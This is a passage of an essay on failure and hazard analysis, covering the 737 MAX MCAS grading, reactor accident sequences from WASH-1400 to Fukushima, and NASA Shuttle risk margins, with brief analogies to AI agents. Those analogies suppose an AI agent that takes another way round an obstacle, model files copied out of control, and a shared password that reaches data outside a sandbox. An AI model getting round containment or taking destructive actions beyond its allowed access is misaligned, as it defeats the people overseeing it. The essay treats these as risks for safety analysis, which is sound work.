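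In March 2016, Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background and that pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser moving by itself. KNKT concluded that the omission made the problem harder for crews to diagnose.

### What the crews faced

The Lion Air aeroplane that crashed on 29 October 2018 had flown with the same fault the day before. On that earlier flight, its left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. Just after take-off, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and it kept shaking for the rest of the flight. Other alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

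That first crew survived. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the captain that the aeroplane was diving, and the captain eventually cut power to the stabiliser. According to KNKT, this took about three minutes and 40 seconds, and MCAS had activated twelve times by then. The crew flew on to Jakarta and landed.

The next crew did not find the solution. They countered more than twenty nose-down movements over six minutes, but after the captain handed over control, the first officer did not re-trim enough after each one. The force needed to hold the column rose above 100 pounds, though the rules allow only 75, and the aeroplane dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

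KNKT gives several reasons why the fault did not look like the runaway stabiliser that pilots had trained for. MCAS stopped and started instead of moving the stabiliser continuously, and the shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts a nose-down movement, but Boeing had designed MCAS to disable this feature while it was operating. An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed did not appear.

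On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began to read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The NTSB later concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began to re-trim about three seconds after it stopped, so he responded roughly twelve seconds after the movement began, rather than the four that had been assumed. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser, but the nose was still trimmed down and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. Near the end of the flight they apparently switched the power back on. MCAS activated again and the aeroplane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

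By then the FAA had issued instructions for dealing with a faulty sensor. Investigators disagree about how far the Ethiopian crew were at fault. According to *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (AviationPros, 2023), the final Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing, and French and American investigators criticised it. *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* (Aviation Week) quotes the NTSB's view that appropriate crew management under existing procedures would have allowed a recovery. Even if the NTSB is right, the "major" classification was wrong, because a severity class has to reflect what crews are likely to do, including their likely mistakes.

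### What regulators changed

The NTSB asked the FAA to require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they rely on pilots to respond to it. It also asked for better ways to test assumptions about pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further and recommended that the FAA check whether each major hazard that depends mainly on crew action could be catastrophic.

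Section 115 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, directs the FAA to require manufacturers to assess the safety of significant changes to an existing airliner using realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must update these assessments after further significant changes and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. Under the FAA's 2024 circular, AC 25.1309-1B, applicants should likewise identify and justify the assumptions, data and methods in their analyses. Regulators can now see assumptions about pilots more easily, but the circular still allows a severity class to depend on those assumptions.

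Boeing also changed MCAS itself. The FAA identified its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabilizer as separate safety issues. The revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and pilots can always counter it with the control column alone.

### Poor application or an unknowable severity

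There is good evidence that Boeing applied a sound method badly. The failure condition was on the list, and the rules already required an analysis of the warnings a crew would receive. Boeing's own instructions gave removing a hazard or designing against it priority over relying on pilots. The FAA had delegated approval of MCAS safety documents to Boeing staff, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic.

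Yet a more careful company could have made much the same mistake. KNKT described the four assumptions as industry standards, and a joint study by the FAA and industry in 2002 had found no available method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The two Lion Air flights also suggest that severity does not depend on the failure alone. The same aeroplane had the same fault on consecutive days, and one crew landed safely while the other crashed. To call the condition potentially catastrophic, a grader would have had to decide how much to rely on the crew.

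The crashes show that the severity grade applied to the machine, crew and cockpit together, and that Boeing had tested only part of that combination. A simulator test with a faulty sensor, all the alerts it sets off and ordinary airline crews would probably have exposed the danger. So the crashes are not, on balance, evidence that engineers cannot grade severity in advance.

This matters for an AI system whose effects depend mostly on context. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its servers but requires an employee to approve each command. The developer lists "agent proposes a command that deletes data" and grades it minor, because the employee will refuse. If Boeing's mistake was mainly poor application, the developer can check this grade by showing real employees such a command on a busy day, after hundreds of harmless requests, and counting how many approve it. But the result would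 hold only for similar workplaces. Airline pilots have licences, similar training and nearly identical cockpits, whereas the people who supervise a general-purpose AI system may share none of these, and some customers will have nobody checking.

If human responses are too variable to predict, the cautious course is to grade each failure as though nobody will step in. For MCAS, the outcome is then clearly the loss of the aeroplane, but for the AI agent it remains unclear, because the deleted data might be an old draft or a hospital's only patient records. The developer would have to grade each deployment separately or put nearly every error in the highest class, and in the second case could no longer use the classes to decide which errors to prevent first.

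The developer could instead grade the agent by the limits on its authority, as the FAA does with autopilots, but those limits may not last. Boeing increased MCAS's authority during a years-long development programme supervised by a regulator, and still did not update the main safety assessment. A customer can increase an AI agent's authority in a minute by giving it another password.

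## Nuclear reactors and accident sequences left out of the analysis

Boeing had listed the failure that brought down two 737 MAX airliners but rated its severity too low. Nuclear engineers have had less trouble with severity because they largely agree that the main event to prevent is the fuel melting. The fuel holds nearly all the dangerous material in a reactor, and a large amount can escape only if the fuel melts. Listing every way this could happen is harder. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to do so for a nuclear power station and to put a probability on the result.

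### From a broken pipe to melted fuel

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because radioactive atoms in the fuel keep decaying and producing heat. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, whether the fuel melts depends on the emergency cooling system, which needs electricity.

An event tree starts with the break and traces each sequence of events that could follow. The table below uses the study's estimate of one large break per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The other figures are invented.

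| Electric power | Emergency cooling | Outcome | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fuel stays intact | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Works | Fails (1 in 100) | Fuel melts | About 1 in 1 million |
| Fails (1 in 500) | Cannot work without power | Fuel melts | 1 in 5 million |

Each row is an accident sequence. The two that end in melted fuel add up to about 1.2 in a million per year.

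The one in 500 chance of losing electric power comes from a fault tree like those aviation engineers draw. The pumps need alternating current, and the controls that switch them on need direct current, so the pumps won't run if either is lost. If each supply has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the two chances add up to one in 500. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the station's own diesel generators both fail. If the chance is one in 20 for the grid and one in 50 for the diesels, multiplying them gives one in 1,000.

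Omissions from the two diagrams have different effects. If nobody thinks of the pipe break, nobody draws its event tree, and all the sequences in that tree fall into r, the unlisted remainder. If somebody overlooks a cause in the fault tree, the list of sequences stays the same, but the affected sequence has the wrong probability. For example, if whatever cut off the grid always disabled the diesels too, the chance of losing alternating current would be one in 20, and the probability of a melt after this break would be about five times higher.

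### How the study chose its sequences

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how General Electric began trying to calculate accident probabilities for the Hanford plutonium reactors in 1953 and found it hard to imagine all the paths to failure. In the 1960s, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, put the probability of a catastrophic accident between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion per year. The AEC recognised that these figures were impossibly low and blamed the difficulty of estimating failures that share a cause.

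The 1975 study was much larger. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. They examined two reactors in detail: Surry 1, in which pressure keeps the water around the fuel from boiling, and Peach Bottom 2, in which the water boils.

An event tree with n headings, counting the initial failure, can have up to 2 to the power (n − 1) sequences, so five headings give at most sixteen. The team removed the impossible ones, such as pumps that run without electricity, and analysed many of the others under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Sequences that still added almost nothing to the risk needed no further analysis, and the team studied the rest more realistically, often several times. About 1,000 sequences ended in melted fuel. For the Surry type of reactor, the team sorted the sequences into 38 groups by the physical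 processes involved, and found that a few sequences accounted for most of the probability of each size of release.

The total came to about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, uncertain by a factor of five either way. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance each year of a core melt at one of them.

The list was useful whether or not the total was right. Reactor designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that at Surry, breaks between half an inch and two inches across were about seven times more likely to end in a core melt. It also found a weakness in two valves that kept high-pressure water out of a low-pressure cooling system. One valve could fail unnoticed, and if the second then failed, water would burst the low-pressure pipes outside the containment building. Testing each valve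 monthly would make this about 20 times less likely.

The team left out sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate its probability. It had not calculated the risk from fires, and had only argued that they were unlikely to do enough damage. Then, in March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. The team used this fire to estimate that fires might cause one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, about a fifth of the figure for all other causes. It concluded that its earlier judgement still held, since the addition was well within the margin of error.

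The Nuclear Regulatory Commission admitted in the study's summary that there was "no way of proving" that the team had considered every sequence that mattered. It based its case that the team had found the important ones partly on the systematic search and partly on physics. The team knew where all the significant radioactive material was, that a large release required melted fuel, and that fuel melts only if the cooling fails or the fuel produces more heat than the cooling can remove. This makes the list of broad causes complete, as with the list of a lift's functions, but does not give the probability of either cause.

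### The Lewis review

Members of Congress complained that the study's summary gave a misleading impression of certainty, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Some had criticised it, some had defended it and others had not been involved. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz et al., 1978) has a short chapter on completeness that is still one of the clearest treatments of the problem.

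The reviewers asked whether analysts can show, with reasonable assurance, that they have left out only small contributions to the overall risk. Nobody claims that event trees and fault trees are complete in a mathematical sense, which is "conceptually impossible". The reviewers counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. In the sum used for the lift, an omission matters once r is at least as large as all the listed probabilities put together.

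The reviewers then separated four questions that people tend to run together:

- Did the team know enough engineering to write down all the significant sequences?
- Did it stop calculating too soon, and so discard sequences that mattered?
- Can the method cope with several failures that have no single cause but cut across different event trees?
- Are reactors simply too complex for anyone to calculate their risk with useful confidence?

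The reviewers had little difficulty with combined failures. The study had found some important examples, and a tree that joins several others has the same form as any other tree, so the question was again whether the analysts had the insight to think of it. The reviewers also considered whether the analysts had stopped too soon. They saw no reason to doubt the team's claim that the discarded sequences added up to very little, but they had not checked it.

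The group disagreed about how much unlisted accident sequences could add to the risk. Since 1975, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk. Early signs of an unlisted type of accident might also have been expected to appear during several hundred reactor-years of operation, but the only possible example was Browns Ferry. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most, and not by ten or more. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a system this complex was much safer than experience had already demonstrated.

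Von Hippel's doubt can be put into numbers. By the rule given earlier for lifts, 300 reactor-years without a core melt show only that the rate is probably below one in 100 per year. The study's figure was 200 times lower, and that difference depended entirely on its list of accident sequences and its calculation. Near misses add some information because they happen more often than accidents, but only if somebody recognises them.

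The factor-of-two test can also miss many small omissions that together double the risk, because the reviewers looked for single sequences that would do so. Fires, at a fifth of the listed total, would not have counted as significant, but ten omissions of that size would triple the total.

Lewis and colleagues approved of the method as a whole. They called fault trees and event trees sound, since these only put logic into practice, and wanted the NRC to use them more. They were much more critical of the numbers. The study had too few data on many components, and sometimes derived a whole probability distribution from a handful of observations. It applied results from two reactors to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. It did not deal adequately with failures that share a cause, and the reviewers were unconvinced that earthquakes, fires and accidents started by people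 contributed as little to the risk as reported. Other errors overstated the risk, such as ignoring operators' ability to improvise in an emergency. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were certain that its margin of error was too narrow, but could not say by how much.

The NRC accepted these findings. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Staff could use the method to compare the importance of different accident sequences, but the commission in effect adopted von Hippel's objection by requiring any comparison of reactors with other dangers to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates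 "well below the values set by experience".

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps in the outer cooling circuit stopped, and the backup pumps failed to deliver water because of a maintenance error. Pressure rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room indicator suggested that the valve had closed. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps that the reactor needed.

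Whether the study had foreseen this depends on how one describes it. A valve stuck open counts as a small leak of cooling water, and the study had identified small leaks followed by a failure of emergency cooling as the most likely route to a core melt at Surry. Bartel points out, however, that it contained no sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off the pumps they needed. The study did include human error. For example, the probability of one type of failure at Surry depended largely on the chance that an operator would fail to reset the cooling system after the first phase of an accident. But it had not modelled an operator who deliberately shut down functioning equipment because he believed the reactor had enough water.

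Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis review and later ran the NRC's research office, said in 2015 that after 40 years there were no important sequences the study had missed. This is a fair claim about the coarse list, although he was closely involved with the method. It is weaker as a defence of the probabilities, since the estimate for "emergency cooling fails" is too low if the fault tree leaves out operators switching the cooling off. The comparison is also inexact because Three Mile Island was built to a different design from Surry.

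The study was more accurate about the consequences of a core melt. It predicted that the containment building would hold back most of the radioactive material in the more likely types of melt. At Three Mile Island, the melted fuel stayed inside the steel reactor vessel, and people nearby received no significant dose.

### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid, and its diesel generators started as they should. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the switching equipment. This left three reactors without adequate cooling, and their fuel melted.

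Analysts had known the general form of this sequence for decades. The 1975 study had identified the loss of both outside and emergency power as an important route to a core melt, and the NRC issued a rule about it in 1988. The study also listed tsunamis, as "tidal waves", among the external events that the team expected to contribute little to the risk. For earthquakes, the team did attempt an estimate. It reasoned that two safety systems would have to fail, and that the probability of this was one in a million if the failures were independent and one in 1,000 if they always occurred together. Lacking better information, it chose the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about three in 100,000, and accepted that this could be wrong by a factor of 30. A wave that floods the whole site is close to the case where both systems always fail together.

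In Japan, the error was underestimating the height of the tsunami. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), originally designed the plant for a tsunami of about three metres, based on one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. It raised the figure to nearly six metres in 2002. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a type of earthquake that government seismologists considered possible could send water more than 15 metres high onto the site. The reactors that later melted stood on ground about ten metres above the sea. TEPCO asked outside experts to study the earthquake assumption further, and had built no new defences against such a wave when one of roughly that height arrived.

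TEPCO had listed the hazard and estimated its size but did not act on the estimate, so preventing this accident did not require anyone to imagine a new kind of accident. This may be evidence that lists work if people take them seriously, although a short record makes it easy to underestimate a listed hazard. American practice for river floods was more cautious in one respect, because it included a margin that designing from the largest event on record does not provide. Engineers combined the worst snow, the fastest thaw and the heaviest rain, which for one site on the Mississippi gave a flood nearly eight times larger than any observed.

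### Calculated and observed rates

By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one in 20,000, about 0.7 core melts would have been expected in that time. The number that actually occurred depends on how one counts:

| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | About 4 times higher |
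| Reactors whose fuel melted | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | About 7 times higher |

The record lies just inside the study's factor of five if we count accidents, but outside it if we count reactors. Counting reactors matches the study, which gave a probability per reactor, and three reactors melted at Fukushima. But they melted for the same reason, so treating them as three separate pieces of evidence exaggerates what the accident shows about reactors elsewhere.

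People also disagree about what belongs in the table. Chernobyl had a very different design from the American reactors and lacked a comparable containment building, so many engineers would leave it out, along with the operating years of similar Soviet reactors. Critics of the industry would add partial melts at early and experimental plants, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. Counting only American commercial reactors of the type the study covered leaves one core melt in several thousand reactor-years, which is too little evidence to confirm or refute the estimate.

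Defenders of lower estimates reply that operators corrected the faults exposed by each accident, so the historical rate overstates the risk from today's reactors. A major NRC study in 1990 used 15 more years of data and found that the plants it examined were safer than the 1975 estimates had suggested. The defenders' argument has some merit, because American operators did change their training and control rooms after 1979. However, engineers could have made the same argument with equal justification before Fukushima, since correcting the faults behind one accident does not prevent accidents that follow unknown sequences.

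Unlike the airliner and lift examples, the comparison still gives a rough measure of how far a calculation based on listed sequences can underestimate risk. For reactors, the factor seems to be between four and seven, not 1,000, though the estimate is very much open to argument. The gap reflects wrong probabilities as well as missing sequences, and it is unclear from the record how much each contributed. Measuring it also took half a century and three disasters, on machines that changed slowly enough for experience with one to be relevant to the next.

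### What regulators do about missing sequences

NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments, first published in 2009, uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubts about what an analysis leaves out, and separates these from doubts about data and models. Some omissions are known to the analysts, such as fires, or accidents while a reactor is shut down. Analysts can show that the omitted risk is too small to matter, put a deliberately pessimistic limit on it, or restrict the decision so that the omission does not affect it. Other omissions are things that nobody has thought of. The guidance offers no calculation for these and relies instead on safety margins, monitoring of plant performance, and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that no single failure or mistake leads to a release.

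The NRC also uses risk estimates in ways that depend less on having a complete list of accident sequences. When an operator wants to change a plant, it calculates the risk before and after, and the regulator looks mainly at the difference. An unlisted sequence that is equally likely before and after the change doesn't affect that difference. This follows the Lewis review's advice to trust comparisons more than totals. But the NRC's benchmark of one case of serious core damage in 10,000 reactor-years applies to the total, so any missing sequence makes a plant look safer than it is. Since 1995, the commission's policy has been to increase the use of probabilistic risk assessment while keeping its older engineering rules and defence in depth.

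The nuclear industry, like aviation, has no calculated bound on the probability of a core melt from unlisted causes. But it does have a way to limit the harm after the worst listed event has happened, which aviation lacks.

### The containment building as a bound on harm

The containment is a nearly airtight building around the reactor. Within limits, it works whatever melted the fuel, so an engineer can assess whether it will withstand a certain pressure without knowing whether the accident began with a stuck valve, a fire or a confused operator. For a reactor like Surry, the study predicted that in the most likely core melts the fuel would eventually sink through the concrete floor and the soil would trap most of the radioactive material. It estimated the probability of an accident that killed ten or more people within about a year at one in three million per reactor-year. By those figures,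 only about one core melt in 150 would kill that many people that soon, though the estimate leaves out later deaths from cancer.

Engineers' best answer to the charge that their lists are incomplete is that they can tolerate not knowing every cause of an accident if a physical barrier limits the effect of all of them. The total amount of radioactive material sets a further limit. The study's team looked for an accident that would release more than its worst category, in which an explosion throws half the molten core out through the roof. The team found no process with enough energy to throw out the whole core, and argued that even this would not make the release any larger. An earlier government study, published in 1957, had estimated an upper limit on the damage without a usable probability, but the limit was so high that it did little to reassure anyone.

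Even with the barrier, analysts still need a list, but a shorter one, of ways to break or bypass the containment rather than ways to melt the fuel. The two faulty valves at Surry were on this shorter list. Together they could cause a leak, disable part of the emergency cooling and open a path to the outside air. They accounted for less than a tenth of core melts but dominated the probability of the largest releases from that reactor.

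A barrier also helps less if it depends on the same things as the equipment it backs up. At Surry, the sprays that lower the pressure inside the containment need electricity. The study estimated that the containment had about a 60% chance of bursting if a power failure melted the core and nobody restored power in time. Containments on boiling-water reactors such as Peach Bottom are smaller, and the study estimated that excess pressure would burst them in most core melts. The reactors that melted at Fukushima had small containments of the same general type. Those containments leaked, hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in the surrounding buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

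Even with these exceptions, containment greatly reduces what an analyst has to foresee, because the source of harm is a known quantity of material in a known place and physics restricts how that material can get out. Molten fuel sinks, boils water and produces gas, but it doesn't search for an open exit. A power station can also keep its fuel behind concrete while sending electricity out through a cable, so sealing in the hazard doesn't stop the station from supplying power.

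A general-purpose AI system often has no equivalent of a reactor's contained, measurable fuel. Its useful and harmful answers leave by the same route. To block all the harmful ones and let the useful ones through, a barrier would have to tell them apart, and somebody would have to specify what to look for. Anyone who obtains the file containing a trained model can copy it and run it elsewhere, so the source of harm may not stay in one place. An AI agent that meets an obstacle may also try another way around it. The possible damage varies from one use to the next, so it can't be estimated by a measurement like weighing the fuel.

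Some uses of AI are more like a reactor. If a company gives an agent only a copy of a database, with no network connection and no way to alter the original, its engineers know what the agent can destroy without having to list the mistakes it might make. They would still have to check for the equivalent of the two valves, such as a shared password that also opens the original. They would also have to check how people use the agent's output, because an employee might copy a harmless-looking program to another machine outside the barrier.

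## Crewed spacecraft and a probability for hazards nobody has listed

NASA cannot limit the harm from an accident with thick concrete, as a reactor's owner can, because a crewed spacecraft has to be light and everyone on board usually dies if it breaks up. Its engineers have instead tried to estimate the risk from hazards their analyses miss and add it to the risk they calculate. The Space Shuttle's 30 years of flights helped them by letting them compare the early estimates with what happened.

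### Estimates of the Shuttle's risk

The Shuttle was a winged orbiter that rode into space attached to a large fuel tank and two solid-fuel booster rockets. It flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights ended in the deaths of all seven people on board. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, and Columbia during its return to Earth in February 2003. The observed rate was about one loss in 68 flights.

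NASA had hoped for something far safer. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* quotes a 1969 report in which NASA planners wanted the crew to be as safe as passengers on a commercial jet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA assured the public when the Shuttle first flew that it was as safe as a Boeing 747.

Opinions inside NASA differed by a factor of a thousand. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper report that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collected the formal estimates:

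| Date | Source of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | A contractor, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A second contractor, with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar NASA analysis, never published | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | NASA's full PRAs after the loss of Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

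The National Academies' *Risk Management Strategy* points out that the 1995 analysis did not count meteoroids or orbital debris, though these were among the main dangers to a vehicle in orbit.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the final PRA model to recalculate the risk at important points in the Shuttle's history. The risk fell from 1 in 12 on the first flight to about 1 in 90 by the last flights. It hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and most of the later improvement came in steps after the two accidents. In the late 1990s, the same period as its most reassuring PRA, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank. More pieces of foam then struck the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues report that the total risk rose by about 80%.

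If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every early flight, NASA would have had only about a 12% chance of completing the first 24 without a loss. It may have been lucky, or the estimate may be biased by hindsight, because a model built after two accidents may give too much weight to their causes. Either way, the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight is impossible to defend, because it would make the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights about one in a million.

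By the time of the Columbia accident, NASA's official estimate of the risk of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 145 per flight, which was much closer to the actual record. Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* calculated that this implied a 55% chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 113 flights.

### Two hazards that engineers already knew about

Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints between the segments of each booster. On Challenger's last flight, hot gas escaped past one of these seals and burned through to the fuel tank. On Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam from the tank knocked a hole in the front edge of a wing during launch. Hot gas entered through the hole when the orbiter re-entered the atmosphere.

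NASA engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. Johnson's *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (2012) lists problems with the booster seals on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger was lost, and significant damage to the heat shield on at least nine flights before Columbia was lost. According to Benjamin and colleagues, engineers underestimated both dangers largely because earlier flights had gone well and because they had not tested their models properly. For example, nobody had checked the model of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions.

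NASA therefore uses a category that is wider than the unlisted remainder. "Unknown and underappreciated" risks include both hazards nobody has thought of and listed hazards given far too low a probability. In the sum used for the lift, the category covers r and any shortfall in the p's. Both Shuttle accidents were of the underappreciated kind. Combining the two kinds is sensible for checking a target, since either can kill a crew, but it means that NASA's figures do not measure r by itself.

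To see how much the two hazards mattered, Benjamin replaced the probabilities for booster failure and debris in Hamlin's model of the first flight with modern, much lower ones. The total risk fell from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42. The gap between the two estimates widened over the following flights. Just before the Challenger accident, the real risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given at the time.

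That factor of five is smaller than the historical error because the hypothetical PRA uses methods and data from 2010, leaving out only the lessons of the two accidents. The contractor's estimate in 1982 was between 80 and 800 times too low.

### Deriving a margin from earlier launchers

One vehicle is a poor guide to the next, so Benjamin and colleagues also looked at nineteen families of rockets that first flew between 1957 and 1998. About 28% of their earliest launches failed to reach orbit, but only 7% of all their launches did. New rockets fail more often because they contain weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and engineers usually fix each one after it has destroyed a rocket. In the four programmes that the researchers studied closely, the chance of a loss halved over roughly the first 40 flights. (For the Shuttle this smooth curve hides Hamlin's finding that the risk stayed flat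 and then dropped.)

Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, give a related reason why calculated risks are too low. A PRA typically describes a mature vehicle, after testing and flying have removed many of the early faults. Cross and Vesely instead estimate the risk of a first launch from historical flight records.

Benjamin and colleagues keep the PRA and correct it. They compare the early loss rate from all causes with the rate that known hazards alone would have produced:

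| Programme | Circumstances | Early risk from all causes, divided by early risk from known hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | Developed from an earlier rocket, with its unreliable parts replaced | About 1 |
| Atlas | New design, moderately strong time pressure | About 3 |
| Space Shuttle | Fairly mature technology, significant time pressure | About 5 |
| Molniya and Soyuz | New design, extreme time pressure | About 10 |

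Only the Shuttle's figure comes from a PRA. Most of the older rockets didn't have one, so nobody can compare their failures with a list engineers made beforehand. The researchers had to infer the share of known hazards from how the failure rate changed over time. They also had to choose how to calculate the starting rate. For Atlas they used the first ten failures, which happened within 19 launches, and they acknowledge that other methods give quite different answers.

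The researchers also looked for support outside spaceflight. For reactors, the fourfold gap between the 1975 study and the accident record may have been tenfold in the early years, when Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened within about 4,000 reactor-years. In one classic data set, hydraulic and mechanical equipment failed up to 12 times as often when new as when mature. The researchers attributed a factor of two to better technology, by analogy with the Shuttle, and the remaining factor of six to faults that nobody had known about or taken seriously enough. These comparisons all suggest a small multiple, but they agree partly because of assumptions like that factor of two.

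### How the margin changes the threshold

Dezfuli, Benjamin and Everett turned these histories into guidelines for the second volume of NASA's handbook on system safety, and the article gives a version of them. Let L be the probability of losing the crew that a PRA calculates from the listed hazards, and M the margin ratio, which is the estimated risk from unknown and underappreciated hazards divided by L. The estimated total risk is then

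L × (1 + M)

NASA's safety threshold, T, is the highest total risk it will tolerate when a vehicle first flies. The vehicle meets the threshold if the total is no higher than T, so the calculated risk has to satisfy

L ≤ T / (1 + M)

The table shows the effect for a threshold of 1 in 100, a round number chosen for illustration:

| Margin ratio M | When it applies | Highest calculated risk allowed |
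|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | 1 in 100 |
| About 1 | A new system with familiar technology and little time pressure, where safety comes before cost and schedule | 1 in 200 |
| About 2 | New technology, with either moderate time pressure or managers who put safety first | 1 in 300 |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | 1 in 500 |
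| Up to 9 | New technology well beyond what the organisation knows, extreme time pressure, and safety clearly in second place | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose a PRA puts a new capsule's risk at 1 in 300. Without a margin, the capsule looks three times safer than the threshold requires. If its builders were in a hurry and treated the schedule as seriously as safety, M is about 4 and the estimated total risk is 5 in 300, or 1 in 60, so the capsule misses the threshold. If they used familiar technology and took their time, M is about 1 and the total is 1 in 150, so the capsule meets it.

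The hardware's calculated risk may be about the same in both cases, and the verdict depends on an opinion about its builders. Someone at NASA would have to write down that the agency's own managers put the schedule ahead of safety, which would be hard to get approved. The guidelines are also rough in places. The researchers' own analysis found almost no extra early risk for Delta, which would give an M of zero. They still use Delta to justify a ratio of about 1, which errs on the safe side.

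A bigger problem is that the formula makes the missing risk proportional to the listed risk. The researchers defend this by pointing out that a good safety measure often protects against more than the hazard that prompted it. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began photographing the orbiter's surface in space to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal meteoroid damage. But they accept that this doesn't hold for narrow fixes. Suppose the capsule's builders add a spare pump that halves the calculated risk to 1 in 600 but does nothing about unlisted hazards. With M at 4, the formula now gives a total of 1 in 120, which meets the threshold. But if the missing risk is still 4 in 300, the real total is about 1 in 67, which is too high.

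By the same arithmetic, forgetting a hazard lowers both L and the allowance for forgotten hazards. Benjamin and colleagues therefore restrict the guidelines to full PRAs whose results agree with experience of similar systems. This restriction matters because applying a ratio of 4 to the contractor's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would have given NASA 1 in 200, still far below 1 in 12. Applying the same ratio to the estimate of 1 in 35 gives 1 in 7, which is too pessimistic but much closer.

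The margin is still reasonable, because leaving it out means assuming that the missing risk is small, and the record doesn't support that assumption for a new vehicle. NASA's outside safety advisers asked in their 2014 report for a healthy margin between calculated risk and the safety threshold. *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) also discusses the practice of comparing a calculated risk, taken at face value, with a threshold. An engineer who allows for a factor of five will be wrong less often than one who allows for nothing. However, the factor comes from the history of other vehicles, and engineers could not derive it by doing more work on the list of hazards.

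### The "other" category and Bayes' theorem

Kaplan and Garrick had hoped to treat their "other" category, for unlisted scenarios, like any ordinary entry in a risk analysis. They would estimate its probability with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The evidence is that no scenario in the category has ever happened, since any that had would already be on the list.

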